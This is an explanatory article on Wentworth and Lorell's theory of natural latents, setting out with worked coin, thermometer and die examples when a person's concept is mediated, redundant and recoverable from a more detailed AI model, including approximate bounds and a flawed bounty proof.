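# When a human concept can be uniquely recovered from a more detailed model: the mediation and redundancy conditions

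## Two models of the same world, and what it means to recover a latent

Natural latents are a kind of hidden variable in probabilistic models. John Wentworth and David Lorell, who research AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want), developed the idea. Suppose that a person and an AI make the same predictions about some part of the world but explain it in different terms. Wentworth and Lorell wanted to know when a concept from the person's explanation must also be in the AI's, even if the AI has no word for it. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives two conditions, mediation and redundancy, that guarantee this, provided that the AI's own hidden variables fully explain how the observations are related. The two researchers also had scientists in mind, because the same mathematics bears on whether a concept in an old theory will carry over into the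 theory that replaces it, as Newtonian gravity carries over into general relativity as a limiting case.

### A room with two thermometers

A room has one thermometer on the left wall and another on the right. A person who reads the left one can guess the right one's reading fairly accurately, and explains this by saying that the room has a temperature. An AI makes exactly the same guesses, but its model tracks the positions and speeds of air molecules and has no variable labeled "temperature".

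The two readings, X1 and X2, are the observables, the variables whose distribution both models predict. Temperature and the molecular state are latents, variables that a model includes to explain the observables but that nobody observes directly. A generative model is a joint probability distribution over the observables and the latents. To produce data from it, one draws a value for the latent, then draws the readings given that value. The AI's model is the finer model because it represents the same room in more detail.

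In a toy version, the room is cold or warm with equal probability. Each thermometer shows 18 or 19 degrees in a cold room and 22 or 23 in a warm one, with an independent fair coin flip deciding between the two readings. In the AI's model, the air has 1,024 equally likely molecular states, 512 of which make the room cold and 512 warm. Both models then assign a probability of 1/8 to each of the eight possible pairs of readings. Wentworth and Lorell call this match agreement on observables. It only has to hold for the readings in question, so the person and the AI can still disagree about other things, such as tomorrow's weather.

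### Counting in bits

The entropy of a variable, H(X), is the uncertainty about it in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip. In the toy room, the temperature T has an entropy of 1 bit, a single reading (four equally likely values) has 2 bits, and the molecular state has 10. Conditional entropy, H(Y|X), is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after learning X. Someone who knows the room is warm still doesn't know whether the left-wall reading X1 is 22 or 23, so H(X1|T) is 1 bit. Someone who has read 22 on the left wall knows the room is warm, so H(T|X1) is 0.

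Mutual information, I(X1;X2), is the drop in uncertainty about one variable that comes from learning the other. Reading the right thermometer cuts the uncertainty about the left one from 2 bits to 1, so their mutual information is 1 bit. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if that drop is zero once the third is known. This holds in the toy room, where someone who knows that it is warm has 1 bit of uncertainty about the left reading both before and after looking at the right one.

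The last quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a distribution Q is from the true distribution P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x)/Q(x)]

Suppose somebody believes the two thermometers are independent and gives each of the sixteen pairs of readings probability 1/16, when in truth eight pairs have probability 1/8 each. If P is the true distribution and Q is the believed one, the divergence is log₂ of (1/8)/(1/16), or 1 bit. Swapping P and Q makes the divergence infinite, because Q allows pairs, such as 18 on the left and 23 on the right, that have zero probability under P.

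Wentworth and Lorell use this divergence to measure how badly a condition fails. They rebuild the actual joint distribution as though the condition held, and the divergence between the actual and rebuilt distributions is the approximation error, ε. For example, one condition requires the observables to be independent given the latent. Temperature satisfies it with an error of 0 bits. A latent that never changes explains none of the one bit of information the thermometers share, so its error is 1 bit.

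The same measure applies to the claim that one variable is a function of another. If X determines Y, then two copies of Y are independent given X, because once X is known, neither copy adds information about the other. Rebuilding the distribution under that assumption includes the factor P(y|x) twice instead of once, and the resulting error is the average of −log P(y|x), which is exactly H(Y|X). So "Y is a function of X to within ε" means that H(Y|X) is at most ε bits.

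### Same predictions, different insides

Two models can agree on observables and still differ internally. For example, a table that lists the eight pairs of readings with their probabilities predicts the toy room as well as the person does, but it contains no latent.

Philosophers of science call the general difficulty underdetermination, which has a milder and a harsher form. An analogy in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates the milder one: infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of data points, but they differ at points nobody has collected yet. Bergström's *Underdetermination of Physical Theory* quotes the American philosopher W. V. Quine on the harsher form: physical theory is "underdetermined even by all possible observations". Wentworth and Lorell start from this harsher case. Their two agents already agree on the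 whole distribution of the observables, so no further thermometer reading could separate them.

Bas van Fraassen's well-known example of such a pair comes from Newtonian mechanics, which makes the same predictions whether the universe as a whole is at rest or moving at a constant velocity. Absolute velocity is therefore a latent on which no observable depends, so a physicist who includes it in a model has no reason to expect it in anyone else's.

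Other theories differ only in their wording. Quine (1975), in *On empirically equivalent systems of the world*, imagined taking a physical theory and switching the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout. The new version contradicts the old one, since it affirms of "electrons" what the old one denied. But Quine said the man in the street would call the difference terminological, and he did not count the case as real underdetermination himself. He asked whether our whole system of the world has rivals that no reinterpretation of its terms, however devious, can reconcile with it, and left the question open. Johannesson (2022), in *Quine's Underdetermination Thesis*, proved that such rivals exist for every consistent theory that postulates infinitely many theoretical entities and has axioms that a mechanical procedure could list.

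Norton (2003) argued that the thesis is little more than speculation based on an impoverished account of induction, and that presenting observationally equivalent theories is a self-defeating way to support it. Einstein took a similar view in a 1918 speech quoted by Bergström, granting that any number of systems of physics might in principle be equally well justified but saying that in practice one had always proved superior. Wentworth and Lorell agree with Einstein about what happens in practice. They point out that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if the learner and the speaker did not already divide up the world in much the same way.

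That evidence shows only a tendency, and they wanted a guarantee. For their purpose, it hardly matters whether good inductive reasoning would favour one of two equivalent theories. A person dealing with an AI needs to know what is in the model the AI actually has, whether or not that model is well justified.

### Recoverable, and unique up to isomorphism

A latent in one model is recoverable from another model if it is a function of the other model's latents. In the toy room, the function is a list that sorts the 1,024 molecular states into two bins, cold and warm. The molecular state M therefore determines the temperature T, so H(T|M) = 0. The temperature doesn't determine the molecular state, because knowing that the room is warm leaves 512 possible states, or 9 bits of uncertainty. Recovery can also be approximate. If the finer model's latents always left a 1% chance that the room was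 cold when it looked warm, or the reverse, the remaining entropy would be about 0.08 bits.

This definition has a small technical problem, because H(T|M) requires a joint distribution over T and M, and neither model supplies one. The person's model does not include M, and the AI's does not include T. The problem does not arise in the toy room, where a single reading determines T. When the data do not determine the latents, a further assumption is needed to connect the two models. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents*, an October 2024 post, assumes that the data are the only link between one agent's latents and the other's. It also mentions ways to avoid this assumption, such as assuming instead that one of the two latents has low entropy given the data.

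Two latents are isomorphic if each is a function of the other, as Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures are. The average energy of the molecules, sorted into "low" and "high", is isomorphic to the person's "cold" and "warm" because the dividing line falls in the same place and only the labels differ. A latent is unique up to isomorphism under a set of conditions if any two latents that meet those conditions are isomorphic. This is the counterpart, for random variables, of Quine's example of electrons and molecules.

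The parallel is limited because Quine and Johannesson asked whether entire theories can be reconciled, while Wentworth and Lorell ask only about a particular latent. The AI's other 9 bits can remain foreign to the person. A proof that irreconcilable rival theories exist is therefore compatible with a proof that some concepts carry over from one rival to the other.

"Recoverable" means only that a function exists, even if nobody has found it or could. The toy list has 1,024 entries, but a real room holds roughly 10²⁷ molecules, and a person looking into a trained AI does not even know which internal numbers stand for which features of the room. Public-key encryption is a clearer example. The scrambled message and the public key together determine the original text, so the conditional entropy of the text given both is zero. But entropy does not measure how hard a function is to compute, and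 the encryption is secure only if nobody can compute this one in a reasonable time. Wentworth and Lorell explicitly claim translatability only in principle, and leave to the agents the hard work of finding out which words refer to which natural latents, over which parts of the world.

The question matters for human values because people have cared about friends and trees, which are latents in their own models, since long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024) explains that an AI needs those same concepts somewhere in its own model to act on such values. This is half of what alignment researchers call the pointers problem.

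### Where the results came from

The programme began as a study of abstraction in general, starting from Wentworth's observation that most of the detail in any chunk of the world makes no difference far away. For example, the exact motion of each molecule on the left side of a room is irrelevant to the right side, and a short summary captures nearly everything that matters there. In slides for a talk, Wentworth stated the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is that most human concepts are summaries of this sort and that a wide range of minds will arrive at approximately the same ones. He was already discussing "information at a distance" in these terms in a May 2022 interview on episode 15 of AXRP, a podcast about AI alignment.

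The hypothesis is a claim about what minds will tend to do, and it needed a definition precise enough to prove things about. *Natural Latents: The Math* provided one in 2023, and describes itself as the product of a year spent distilling earlier results and examples. Its main stated advance is that it handles approximation, which the older results did not. In the comments under that post, Wentworth explained that the distribution of the observables is given, while a latent is a tool one chooses for representing or reasoning about that distribution.

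During 2024 the emphasis moved to pairs of agents. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* compared a person who models a string of numbers as rolls of a biased die with a neural network that predicts the same numbers by some complicated method of its own. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* considered two agents with the same spreadsheet and argued that the natural latent conditions are both necessary and sufficient for the desired guarantee.

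In their March 2025 draft, Wentworth and Lorell asked when one agent's latents can be "faithfully expressed" in terms of the other's. In the September 2025 version, they ask when one agent's latents are a function of the other's, which is a stricter requirement. In the forum edition of *Natural Latents*, they describe the September text as an overhaul of a paper they now judge mediocre, written about a year earlier for the proceedings of the ILIAD conference. They write that the earlier paper used stochastic natural latents, which may carry random noise unrelated to the observables, so every result needed an ugly caveat. The September paper uses deterministic latents, which each observable fixes by itself. When they wrote the earlier paper, they knew the deterministic version was cleaner, but they avoided it because they feared it would apply to too little of the real world.

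## What mediation and redundancy each guarantee

For deterministic latents, each of the two conditions fits on one line. A latent Λ is a mediator between X1 and X2 if they are independent given Λ:

P(x1, x2 | λ) = P(x1 | λ) · P(x2 | λ) for every λ, or equivalently I(X1;X2|Λ) = 0

A latent Λ is redundant over X1 and X2 if each of them determines it separately:

Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2) with probability 1, or equivalently H(Λ|X1) = H(Λ|X2) = 0

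Wentworth and Lorell call a redundant latent a "redund". One of their examples is the colour of a bicycle in a photograph, which a viewer can tell from any one small patch of the picture. A natural latent is both a mediator and a redund. Roughly, a mediator must contain everything that the observables share, and a redund can't contain anything else.

### Two shared coin flips

Maya and Tom watch the same two coin flips, A and B, and each writes down both results. Each then flips another coin in private and adds the result to their own note. Maya's note is X1 = (A, B, N1) and Tom's is X2 = (A, B, N2), where all four flips are fair and independent. Each note holds 3 bits, and the two notes have 2 bits of mutual information, because someone who has read Maya's note is unsure only of Tom's private flip.

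The pair (A,B) is a natural latent here. Either note is enough to determine it, and anyone who knows it can learn nothing more about one note from the other. A alone is a redund but not a mediator, because someone who knows only A can still learn B from Maya's note and so predict Tom's note better. Maya's whole note, treated as a latent, is a mediator but not a redund, because Tom's note is not enough to determine N1. The table lists these cases and a few others. "A xor B" is a bit that is 1 if the two shared flips differ and 0 if they match.

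| Latent | Bits the notes still share, given the latent | Bits of the latent that Maya's note leaves unknown | Bits that Tom's note leaves unknown | Mediator | Redund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 2 | 0 | 0 | no | yes |
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | no | yes |
| A xor B | 1 | 0 | 0 | no | yes |
| (A, B) | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
| X1, Maya's note | 0 | 0 | 1 | yes | no |
| All four flips | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes | no |
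| N1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | no | no |

*A Visual Guide to Natural Latents* describes an extreme case of each condition. A constant always satisfies redundancy, because it contains no information and therefore none that is private to one observable. A latent with a separate value for every pair of observations always mediates, because knowing its value fixes both observations and leaves no dependence between them.

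### A mediator determines every redund

By Theorem 1 in *Natural Latents*, if Λ is a mediator between the observables and R is a redund over them, then Λ determines R. For translation, R is the person's concept and Λ is whatever the AI has in its model.

To prove it, take any value λ that the AI's latent can have, and let p be the probability, given λ, that R has some particular value r. Because R equals both f1(X1) and f2(X2), the events f1(X1) = r and f2(X2) = r each have probability p given λ, and so does the event that both happen. But X1 and X2 are independent given λ, so the probability that both happen is also p². Therefore p = p², so p is either 0 or 1. This holds for every r, so given λ, one value of R has probability 1 and all the others have probability 0. Hence H(R|Λ) = 0.

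Similarly, suppose two students in separate rooms always hand in the same answer, and they share only the instruction sheet their teacher gave them. The sheet must determine the answer, because otherwise the students would sometimes disagree.

The argument also has a one-line version in bits:

H(R|Λ) = I(f1(X1);f2(X2)|Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) = 0

The first equality holds because identical variables share all their entropy. The inequality holds because processing X1 and X2 separately cannot create shared information. This form also makes it clear that a small failure of mediation weakens the result only slightly.

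Wentworth and Lorell prove the theorem with diagrams. They draw arrows from Λ to X1 and X2, attach a copy of R to each observable, and show that Λ then mediates between two copies of R, which is possible only if Λ determines R. The proof needs both copies, so redundancy must hold over at least two observables, as Wentworth and Lorell told a reader who asked whether one was enough. With only one observable, a constant would count as a mediator, but a constant can't determine an R that varies. If there are more than two observables, any two that each determine R are enough, provided that Λ mediates between them.

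The proof uses agreement on observables at one point. Under the person's distribution, f1(X1) always equals f2(X2), and the same holds in the AI's model because the AI assigns the same distribution to the notes. Mediation only has to hold within the AI's own model. Wentworth and Lorell confirmed this after one reader supposed that the observables must "actually" be independent given the latent, in some sense outside anyone's model.

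The AI's model also supplies the joint distribution that H(R|Λ) requires, because it covers both Λ and Maya's note, and the note determines R.

### The smallest mediator and the largest redund

A natural latent is a redund, so every mediator determines it. Wentworth and Lorell call this minimality among mediators. In the coin example, every mediator must determine (A,B), so it has at least 2 bits of entropy. In the toy room, temperature is a natural latent over the two thermometer readings and the molecular state is a mediator, so the molecular state must determine the temperature.

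A natural latent is also a mediator, so it determines every redund, which makes it maximal among redunds. Every redund over the two notes is therefore a function of (A,B). There are 15 such functions up to relabelling, one for each way of sorting the four outcomes of two flips into groups. They range from the constant, which puts all four outcomes in one group, to (A,B) itself, which keeps them all separate.

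Now suppose the person and the AI each have a natural latent over the notes. Each latent is both a mediator and a redund, so each determines the other and the two are isomorphic. For example, the person might use the pair (A,B), while the AI uses the number 2A + B, which runs from 0 to 3.

Wentworth and Lorell expect both extremes to matter in practice. A system that predicts some observables from others through a narrow channel tends to keep the smallest mediator, and a system that must not depend on any single input tends to track redundant information. They offer this as intuition and do not prove it.

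### Recoverable but not unique

A latent can be recoverable without being unique. Suppose the person's concept is A, whether the first shared coin came up heads. A is a redund, so any AI whose latents mediate must determine it. But B and A xor B are also redunds, each with exactly 1 bit, and none of the three determines another. An engineer who searched the AI for a fair bit that both notes reveal would find three candidates, and couldn't tell from the redundancy condition which one the person had in mind.

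Mediation alone gives neither recoverability nor uniqueness. Maya's note and Tom's note are both 3-bit mediators, but an AI that uses Tom's note as its latent has no record of N1. A person who thinks in terms of Maya's whole note therefore isn't guaranteed to find it in the AI's latent. Only a latent that satisfies both conditions is unique up to isomorphism.

The difference matters for ordinary concepts because most of them explain only part of what the observables share. Patches of a bicycle photograph share the colour of the paint, but they also share the lighting and the camera's focus, so the colour can be a redund without being a mediator. By Theorem 1, an AI that fully explains how the patches are related must have the information about colour, but a person who wants the AI to use it still has to specify colour rather than something else that every patch shows.

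### What the AI's model has to contain

The guarantee covers the AI's latents taken together, so no single latent has to match the person's concept. For example, an AI might generate the notes from three independent fair bits, U, V and B, by setting A to U xor V. Its predictions are perfect and its latents mediate. U and V together determine A, but neither alone carries any information about it, so H(A|U) and H(A|V) are both 1 bit. An inspector who examined the AI's variables one at a time would wrongly conclude that it lacked the concept.

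The AI's latents must also mediate, which rules out some models that predict well. Suppose an AI has B as its only latent and, given B, draws the two notes jointly from a table. It predicts the notes as well as any other model, but its latent leaves A completely uncertain. The second bit that the notes share comes from the table, which the theorem doesn't cover. Wentworth and Lorell justify the assumption by saying that people who build a generative model typically aim for latents that explain all the interactions between the observables. That reasonably describes what a modeller wants, but a researcher would have to check whether the internal variables of a particular trained system meet the standard.

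The two agents must also divide the world into observables the same way. If the AI's latents mediate between two other notes, Theorem 1 does not apply to Maya's and Tom's.

One reader of the forum edition suggested a reason to look for a redund in the AI even though it can be read from either note. The person and the AI first agree on a distribution over some future observations. The AI then gathers evidence about them, and the person reads the redund from the AI's updated latents before the observations come in. This works in principle because a relationship that holds with probability 1 still holds after any update on evidence. Wentworth and Lorell agreed, but warned that they would expect trouble with such updates if the agents' initial agreement was only approximate. The same reader pointed out that people often care about things that ordinary sensors do not come close to determining.

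### Why the guarantee requires redundancy

Theorem 2 gives the converse. Suppose the person's latent mediates and the two agents agree on the observables. Then the person's latent is recoverable from every AI whose latents mediate if and only if that latent is natural. The "if" half already follows from minimality among mediators.

For the "only if" half, Wentworth and Lorell consider an AI that uses Maya's note as its latent. It draws Maya's note first and then draws Tom's from its distribution given Maya's, so its predictions are correct. Its latent mediates because, once Maya's note is known, Tom's adds no information about it. If the person's latent can be recovered from this AI's latent, then Maya's note determines it. Another AI could use Tom's note instead, so Tom's note must also determine the person's latent. A latent that both notes determine is called a redund.

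The word "every" matters here. A commenter on the forum edition made this point about the paper's diagram, which shows only one AI. If an AI's latents include all four flips, they determine N1, even though N1 is not a redund. So a concept that fails redundancy may still be present in a particular AI, but the person can't know this from the observables alone.

Another comment there concerned the assumption that the person's latent mediates, which the guarantee does not imply. A constant is recoverable from every model but mediates only between independent observables. In the coin example, A has some content and is recoverable from every mediating model, but it is not natural. Among mediators, only natural latents guarantee translation. Wentworth and Lorell make this claim without restricting it to mediators, but without that restriction, the latents that guarantee translation are exactly the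 redunds.

*Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* made this argument in 2024 for any number of observables, which it represented as columns of a spreadsheet. With three or more columns, a single column may not mediate between the others. But any set that leaves out only one column does mediate, because only the omitted column remains uncertain. An AI may use any such set as its latent, so the person's latent must be a function of every such set. This is the weak form of redundancy, which is the same as the strong form when there are only two observables.

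Suppose three columns contain C, D and C xor D, where C and D are independent fair bits. Any two columns reveal both C and D, but no single column does, so the pair (C, D) is redundant only in the weak form. Weak redundancy is still enough for exact recovery from a mediating latent. Given any value of that latent, the columns are independent, so every combination of individually possible entries is possible. You can get from any of these combinations to any other by changing one column at a time. None of these changes can alter a weak redund, because the other columns determine it, so its value is the same for every combination. The 2024 post allowed stochastic latents and claimed recovery only up to independent noise.

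### Would an AI use such a latent?

An AI that treats Maya's note as the hidden explanation of Tom's seems contrived, like explaining the reading on the right wall's thermometer by the reading on the left wall's. If no real AI is built this way, we may learn little about real AIs from a proof that relies on one. Wentworth and Lorell allow for this objection in their abstract by claiming that their conditions are the most general "absent further constraints", since a rule against contrived latents would be a further constraint.

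These latents are less strange than they look, since a program that predicts each item in a sequence from the one before it works this way. More importantly, the proof doesn't need them when an exact natural latent exists. If an AI uses (A,B), the most sensible latent available, then whatever a person can recover from the AI is a function of (A,B). Each note determines (A,B) and therefore any function of it, so what the person recovers is again a redund. Banning contrived latents therefore doesn't extend the guarantee to anything new, as long as the natural latent remains allowed. The objection matters only when no exact natural latent exists.

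Other constraints extend this guarantee. Suppose that Maya tells a friend the result of her private flip, the friend writes it down as X3 = N1, and the AI's latents must now mediate among all three notes. Neither (A,B) nor Tom's note is still an acceptable latent, because X1 and X3 share a bit that neither accounts for. N1 is a redund over Maya's note and her friend's, so the AI's latents must determine it, even though Tom's note doesn't reveal it. An AI that has to explain a large part of the world must meet many such requirements, and each makes more of a person's concepts recoverable, though still through redundancy over some pair of observables. Restricting the mathematical form of the AI's model can also strengthen the result, and the identifiability theorems use such restrictions.

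A commenter on *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* raised a different objection about realism, that two agents almost never see the same data. The reply conceded that the model is a toy in that respect.

### When an exact natural latent exists

Not every pair of observables has a natural latent. If one exists, the two observables satisfy a deterministic constraint, f1(X1) = f2(X2). Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an exact natural latent exists if and only if the observables are independent given the value shared by both sides of such a constraint.

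The possible notes can be laid out in a grid, with Maya's eight down the side and Tom's eight along the top. Only 16 of the 64 cells have nonzero probability, and each has probability 1/16. When the notes are sorted by their shared flips, these cells form four two-by-two blocks along the diagonal. The pair (A,B) identifies the block, and within a block the row gives no information about the column. Knowing only A narrows the notes to a group of two blocks. Each group includes empty cells, so within it the row still gives information about the column. Maya's note identifies a single row within a block, which Tom's note can't determine.

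We can also use the grid to find a natural latent. We pick a row, mark every column that can occur with it, then mark every row that can occur with those columns, and continue until there is nothing new to mark. The marked rows and columns form one block. We then repeat this with the remaining rows. A redund must have the same value throughout a block, so the block label is the largest redund and the only candidate for a natural latent. Finally, we check whether the row and column are independent inside each block. If they are not, the two observables have no exact natural latent.

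*A Visual Guide to Natural Latents* uses a field of tulips and sunflowers. All the tulips are red and less than a metre tall, and all the sunflowers are yellow and taller than a metre and a half. Colour and height then form two blocks, and the species is a natural latent if colour and height are independent within each species. The blocks can differ in size and have uneven probabilities inside them. Reordering the rows scatters the blocks across the page without changing the latent. The guide stresses that the species is natural only relative to these data. If someone painted every tulip the same yellow as the sunflowers, colour would no longer reveal the species, so the species would not be a redund over colour and height.

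A small amount of noise can also rule out an exact natural latent. Suppose Maya and Tom each have a 1% chance of miscopying each shared flip. Every cell of the grid then has nonzero probability, so the whole grid becomes a single block and the only redund left is a constant. The notes still share nearly 2 bits, which a constant cannot explain, so no exact natural latent exists. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* reaches the same conclusion. It shows that an exact natural latent exists only if two older measures of shared information, one from Gács and Körner and one from Wyner, are equal, and that 1% noise makes them differ. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* finds that when two correlated observables jointly follow a bell curve, any exactly redundant latent is independent of the whole system. Wentworth and Lorell say that the interesting natural latents are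 usually approximate.

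## How the guarantee weakens when the conditions hold only approximately

Suppose again that Maya and Tom each have a 1% chance of miscopying each shared flip. Their notes then have no exact natural latent, but they do have a good approximate one. Let R be the two shared flips as Maya wrote them down. Maya's note determines R exactly, while Tom's determines it only approximately, because their copies of a flip disagree 1.98% of the time. This leaves 0.14 bits of uncertainty per flip, or 0.28 bits for the pair. R also mediates exactly between the notes, because the rest of Maya's note is her private flip, which is independent of Tom's note.

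If an AI predicts the same notes and its latents mediate between them, those latents can be missing at most 0.28 of R's 2 bits. This bound comes from the approximate version of Theorem 1, which allows the two conditions to hold only approximately but still assumes that both models assign exactly the same probabilities to the notes, so even a tiny difference between their predictions needs separate treatment.

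### How the errors add up

For any latent Λ and any candidate redund R,

H(R|Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) + H(R|X1) + H(R|X2)

On the right are Λ's mediation error and R's two redundancy errors. The proof takes four steps:

1. Split the uncertainty about R into the part that X1 would remove and the part that would remain: H(R|Λ) = I(R;X1|Λ) + H(R|X1,Λ). Extra knowledge never raises average uncertainty, so the last term is at most H(R|X1).
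2. R and X2 together reveal at least as much about X1 as R does alone, so I(R;X1|Λ) ≤ I(R,X2;X1|Λ).
3. Count what X2 reveals about X1 and then what R adds: I(R,X2;X1|Λ) = I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(R;X1|X2,Λ).
4. X1 can't remove more uncertainty about R than there is, so the last term is at most H(R|X2,Λ), which is at most H(R|X2).

Adding the pieces gives a bound of 0.28 bits on the remaining uncertainty about R. An AI that uses the true flips (A,B) as its latent leaves 0.16 bits. An AI that uses Tom's whole note leaves exactly 0.28, so no general argument could give a smaller bound from these three errors.

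Wentworth and Lorell reach the same result with diagrams, using what they call the Dangly Bit Lemma. If X determines Y to within ε bits, then attaching an extra copy of Y to X in any diagram adds at most ε to the diagram's error. The exact increase is the information Y shares with the diagram's other variables given X, which can't exceed H(Y|X). To prove Theorem 1, they attach two copies of R, which adds at most the two redundancy errors to the mediation error. They then drop X1 and X2, which can't increase the error, and the remaining diagram's error is H(R|Λ). The same short proof appears in a 2024 post, *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*.

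If the observables don't determine R, many joint distributions over R and Λ agree with both models. The bound holds for all of them, because the redundancy errors depend only on the person's model and the mediation error depends only on the AI's.

The converse also holds approximately. Suppose a person can recover a latent to within ε from every AI whose latents mediate. One such AI uses Maya's note and another uses Tom's, so each redundancy error is at most ε. In the other direction, two redundancy errors of ε each guarantee recovery to within 2ε. If the person and the AI both have approximate natural latents, each latent nearly determines the other.

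A small remaining entropy also means that the latent can be guessed accurately. By a standard inequality, the best guess is wrong with a probability of at most half the number of bits left, so 0.12 bits allows an error rate of at most 6%. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* left open whether low entropy implies accurate guessing in this sense, and the inequality shows that it does. But a guess can be accurate even when the remaining entropy is not small. If a guess is right 99% of the time but the other 1% is spread evenly over 2¹⁰⁰ possible values, more than 1 bit remains. All these figures are averages, so they can be small even if the AI's latents give almost no information about R in rare cases. This matters if an AI looks for unusual outcomes.

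### Two thousand flips of a biased coin

In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which tells her whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are X1 and X2, the bias is Λ, and the median of the first batch is R.

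The flips are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is 0. The first batch determines its own median, so the redundancy error for that batch is also 0. The second batch usually has the same median, but not always, and Wentworth and Lorell calculated that it leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median.

A rough check gives nearly the same number. A batch of 1,000 flips determines the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is uncertain only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. That happens about 6% of the time, and the uncertainty about the median is then roughly 1 bit, which gives an average of about 0.06 bits.

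Wentworth and Lorell's general statement uses the larger redundancy error twice, which gives a bound of about 0.12 bits. Tracking the two errors separately, which they leave as an exercise, lowers the bound to 0.058 bits. The true value of H(R|Λ) is lower still, about 0.041 bits, because the exact bias predicts the first batch better than an estimate from 1,000 flips does.

The median can be recovered from the bias, but it is far from being a natural latent. The two batches share almost 4 bits of information because each narrows down the bias quite precisely, and the median accounts for less than 1 bit of that.

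### Why it helps to group the observables

Wentworth and Lorell also consider 1,000 rolls of a die of unknown bias. If each roll is an observable, strong redundancy fails badly because one roll gives very little information about the bias. Weak redundancy holds quite well because any 999 rolls give nearly the same estimate as all 1,000. The gap between the two forms can be large even with fewer observables, such as 24 measurements of one quantity, each with random noise half as large as the typical variation in the quantity itself. A single measurement gives 2.14 bits less information about the quantity than all 24 do, whereas any 23 give only 0.03 bits less.

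Weak redundancy is easier to satisfy but gives a poor bound. The proof for the exact case changes one observable at a time and uses the others to show that the latent stays the same. In the approximate case, each change adds an error, so the bound grows with the number of observables.

Suppose the person's concept is whether the die favours even numbers, and every frequency of even numbers is equally likely beforehand. After 999 rolls, about 0.04 bits of uncertainty remain. Adding up a thousand errors of that size gives a bound of about 41 bits, which is uninformative because the concept has only 1 bit.

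Wentworth and Lorell lower the bound by treating the first 500 rolls as one observable and the last 500 as another. Each half leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about whether the die favours even numbers. That is slightly more than 0.04, but there are now only two errors to add, so the bound falls to about 0.12 bits.

Grouping the rolls into two halves adds no requirement for the AI's latent, because any latent that makes all 1,000 rolls independent of one another also makes the two halves independent. The person's concept, however, must be readable from either half alone.

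### Latents that the data don't fully determine

If the latent for Carol's two batches is the coin's bias itself, it satisfies the mediation condition exactly. But the bias is a real number with infinitely many digits, and 1,000 flips determine only the first few. H(Λ|X1) is therefore infinite, so the bias fails the redundancy condition.

That seems the wrong verdict, because either batch reveals nearly everything that both batches together reveal about the bias. The stochastic version of redundancy captures this. It requires that once somebody has seen one observable, the other adds little about the latent:

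I(Λ;X2|X1) ≤ ε and I(Λ;X1|X2) ≤ ε

For Carol's coin, each of these errors is about half a bit. A deterministic natural latent is always a stochastic one, because the second observable can't remove more uncertainty than the first one left. The reverse is false, because adding the result of an unrelated coin flip to a stochastic natural latent doesn't change any of its three errors.

Rounding the bias makes it more deterministic. Suppose we divide the interval from 0 to 1 into equal ranges, and the latent is now the range that contains the first batch's share of heads. The first batch always determines this latent, so only the second batch contributes a redundancy error. The table gives the approximate errors in bits.

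| Number of ranges | Mediation error | Redundancy error, second batch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.94 | 0.06 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 2.04 | 0.16 | 2.20 |
| 8 | 1.23 | 0.35 | 1.58 |
| 16 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 1.32 |
| 32 | 0.25 | 1.37 | 1.62 |

With few ranges, the second batch nearly always indicates the right one, but the latent misses much of what the batches share. Adding ranges lets the latent capture almost all of it, but the second batch then often indicates a neighbouring range. Sixteen ranges give the lowest total in the table, 1.32 bits. The unrounded bias totals 1 bit under the stochastic definition, so requiring a deterministic latent raises the total by about a third in this case.

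Theorem 1 needs deterministic redundancy. For stochastic latents, Wentworth and Lorell could guarantee only that the AI's latent contains nearly everything the observables reveal about the person's latent, though the person's latent itself might remain uncertain. They wanted to know whether every good stochastic natural latent comes with a deterministic one that is nearly as good. If so, a researcher can use the simpler deterministic theory without giving up any cases.

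According to *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), stochastic natural latents are relatively easy to find in a dataset by looking for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. Given the theorem, a researcher who found three such variables could then look for the deterministic constraint that links them.

If an exact stochastic natural latent exists, then the block label is a deterministic natural latent. This argument fails when the conditions hold only approximately, because a little noise can merge all the blocks.

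### A proof that failed

In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that a stochastic natural latent with error ε guarantees a deterministic one with error of roughly ε. They said 2ε or 3ε would be fine. The bound had to hold for large errors as well as small ones and shrink to zero along with ε.

Four months later they closed the bounty themselves with a proof that gave a factor of 9. They first discarded the original latent and drew a new value from its distribution given Tom's note alone. Given Tom's note, Maya's note then adds nothing about the new value, so one redundancy condition holds exactly. Among the latents with this property, they next took one for which no other error could be reduced without increasing another. Any two of its values that were compatible with the same note from Tom could be merged without increasing any error, and after all such mergers Tom's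 note determined the latent.

The argument depended on the claim that resampling adds little error to the other conditions, which Wentworth and Lorell had argued for in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025). They first mixed the latent with a constant, which scales all the errors down by the same factor, so that a proof for tiny errors would also cover large ones. For tiny errors, they replaced the KL divergence with the squared Euclidean distance between the square roots of the probabilities, then used ordinary geometry to derive the bound.

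Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood had planned to try for the bounty but worked through the finished proof instead, and found the flaw after about 20 hours. The straight-line approximation is accurate only if the ratio of the two distributions' probabilities is close to 1 for every outcome. Scaling down shrinks the difference between two probabilities but doesn't change their ratio. If one distribution gives an outcome a hundred times the probability that the other does, the true divergence is more than twice the approximate one, however rare the outcome.

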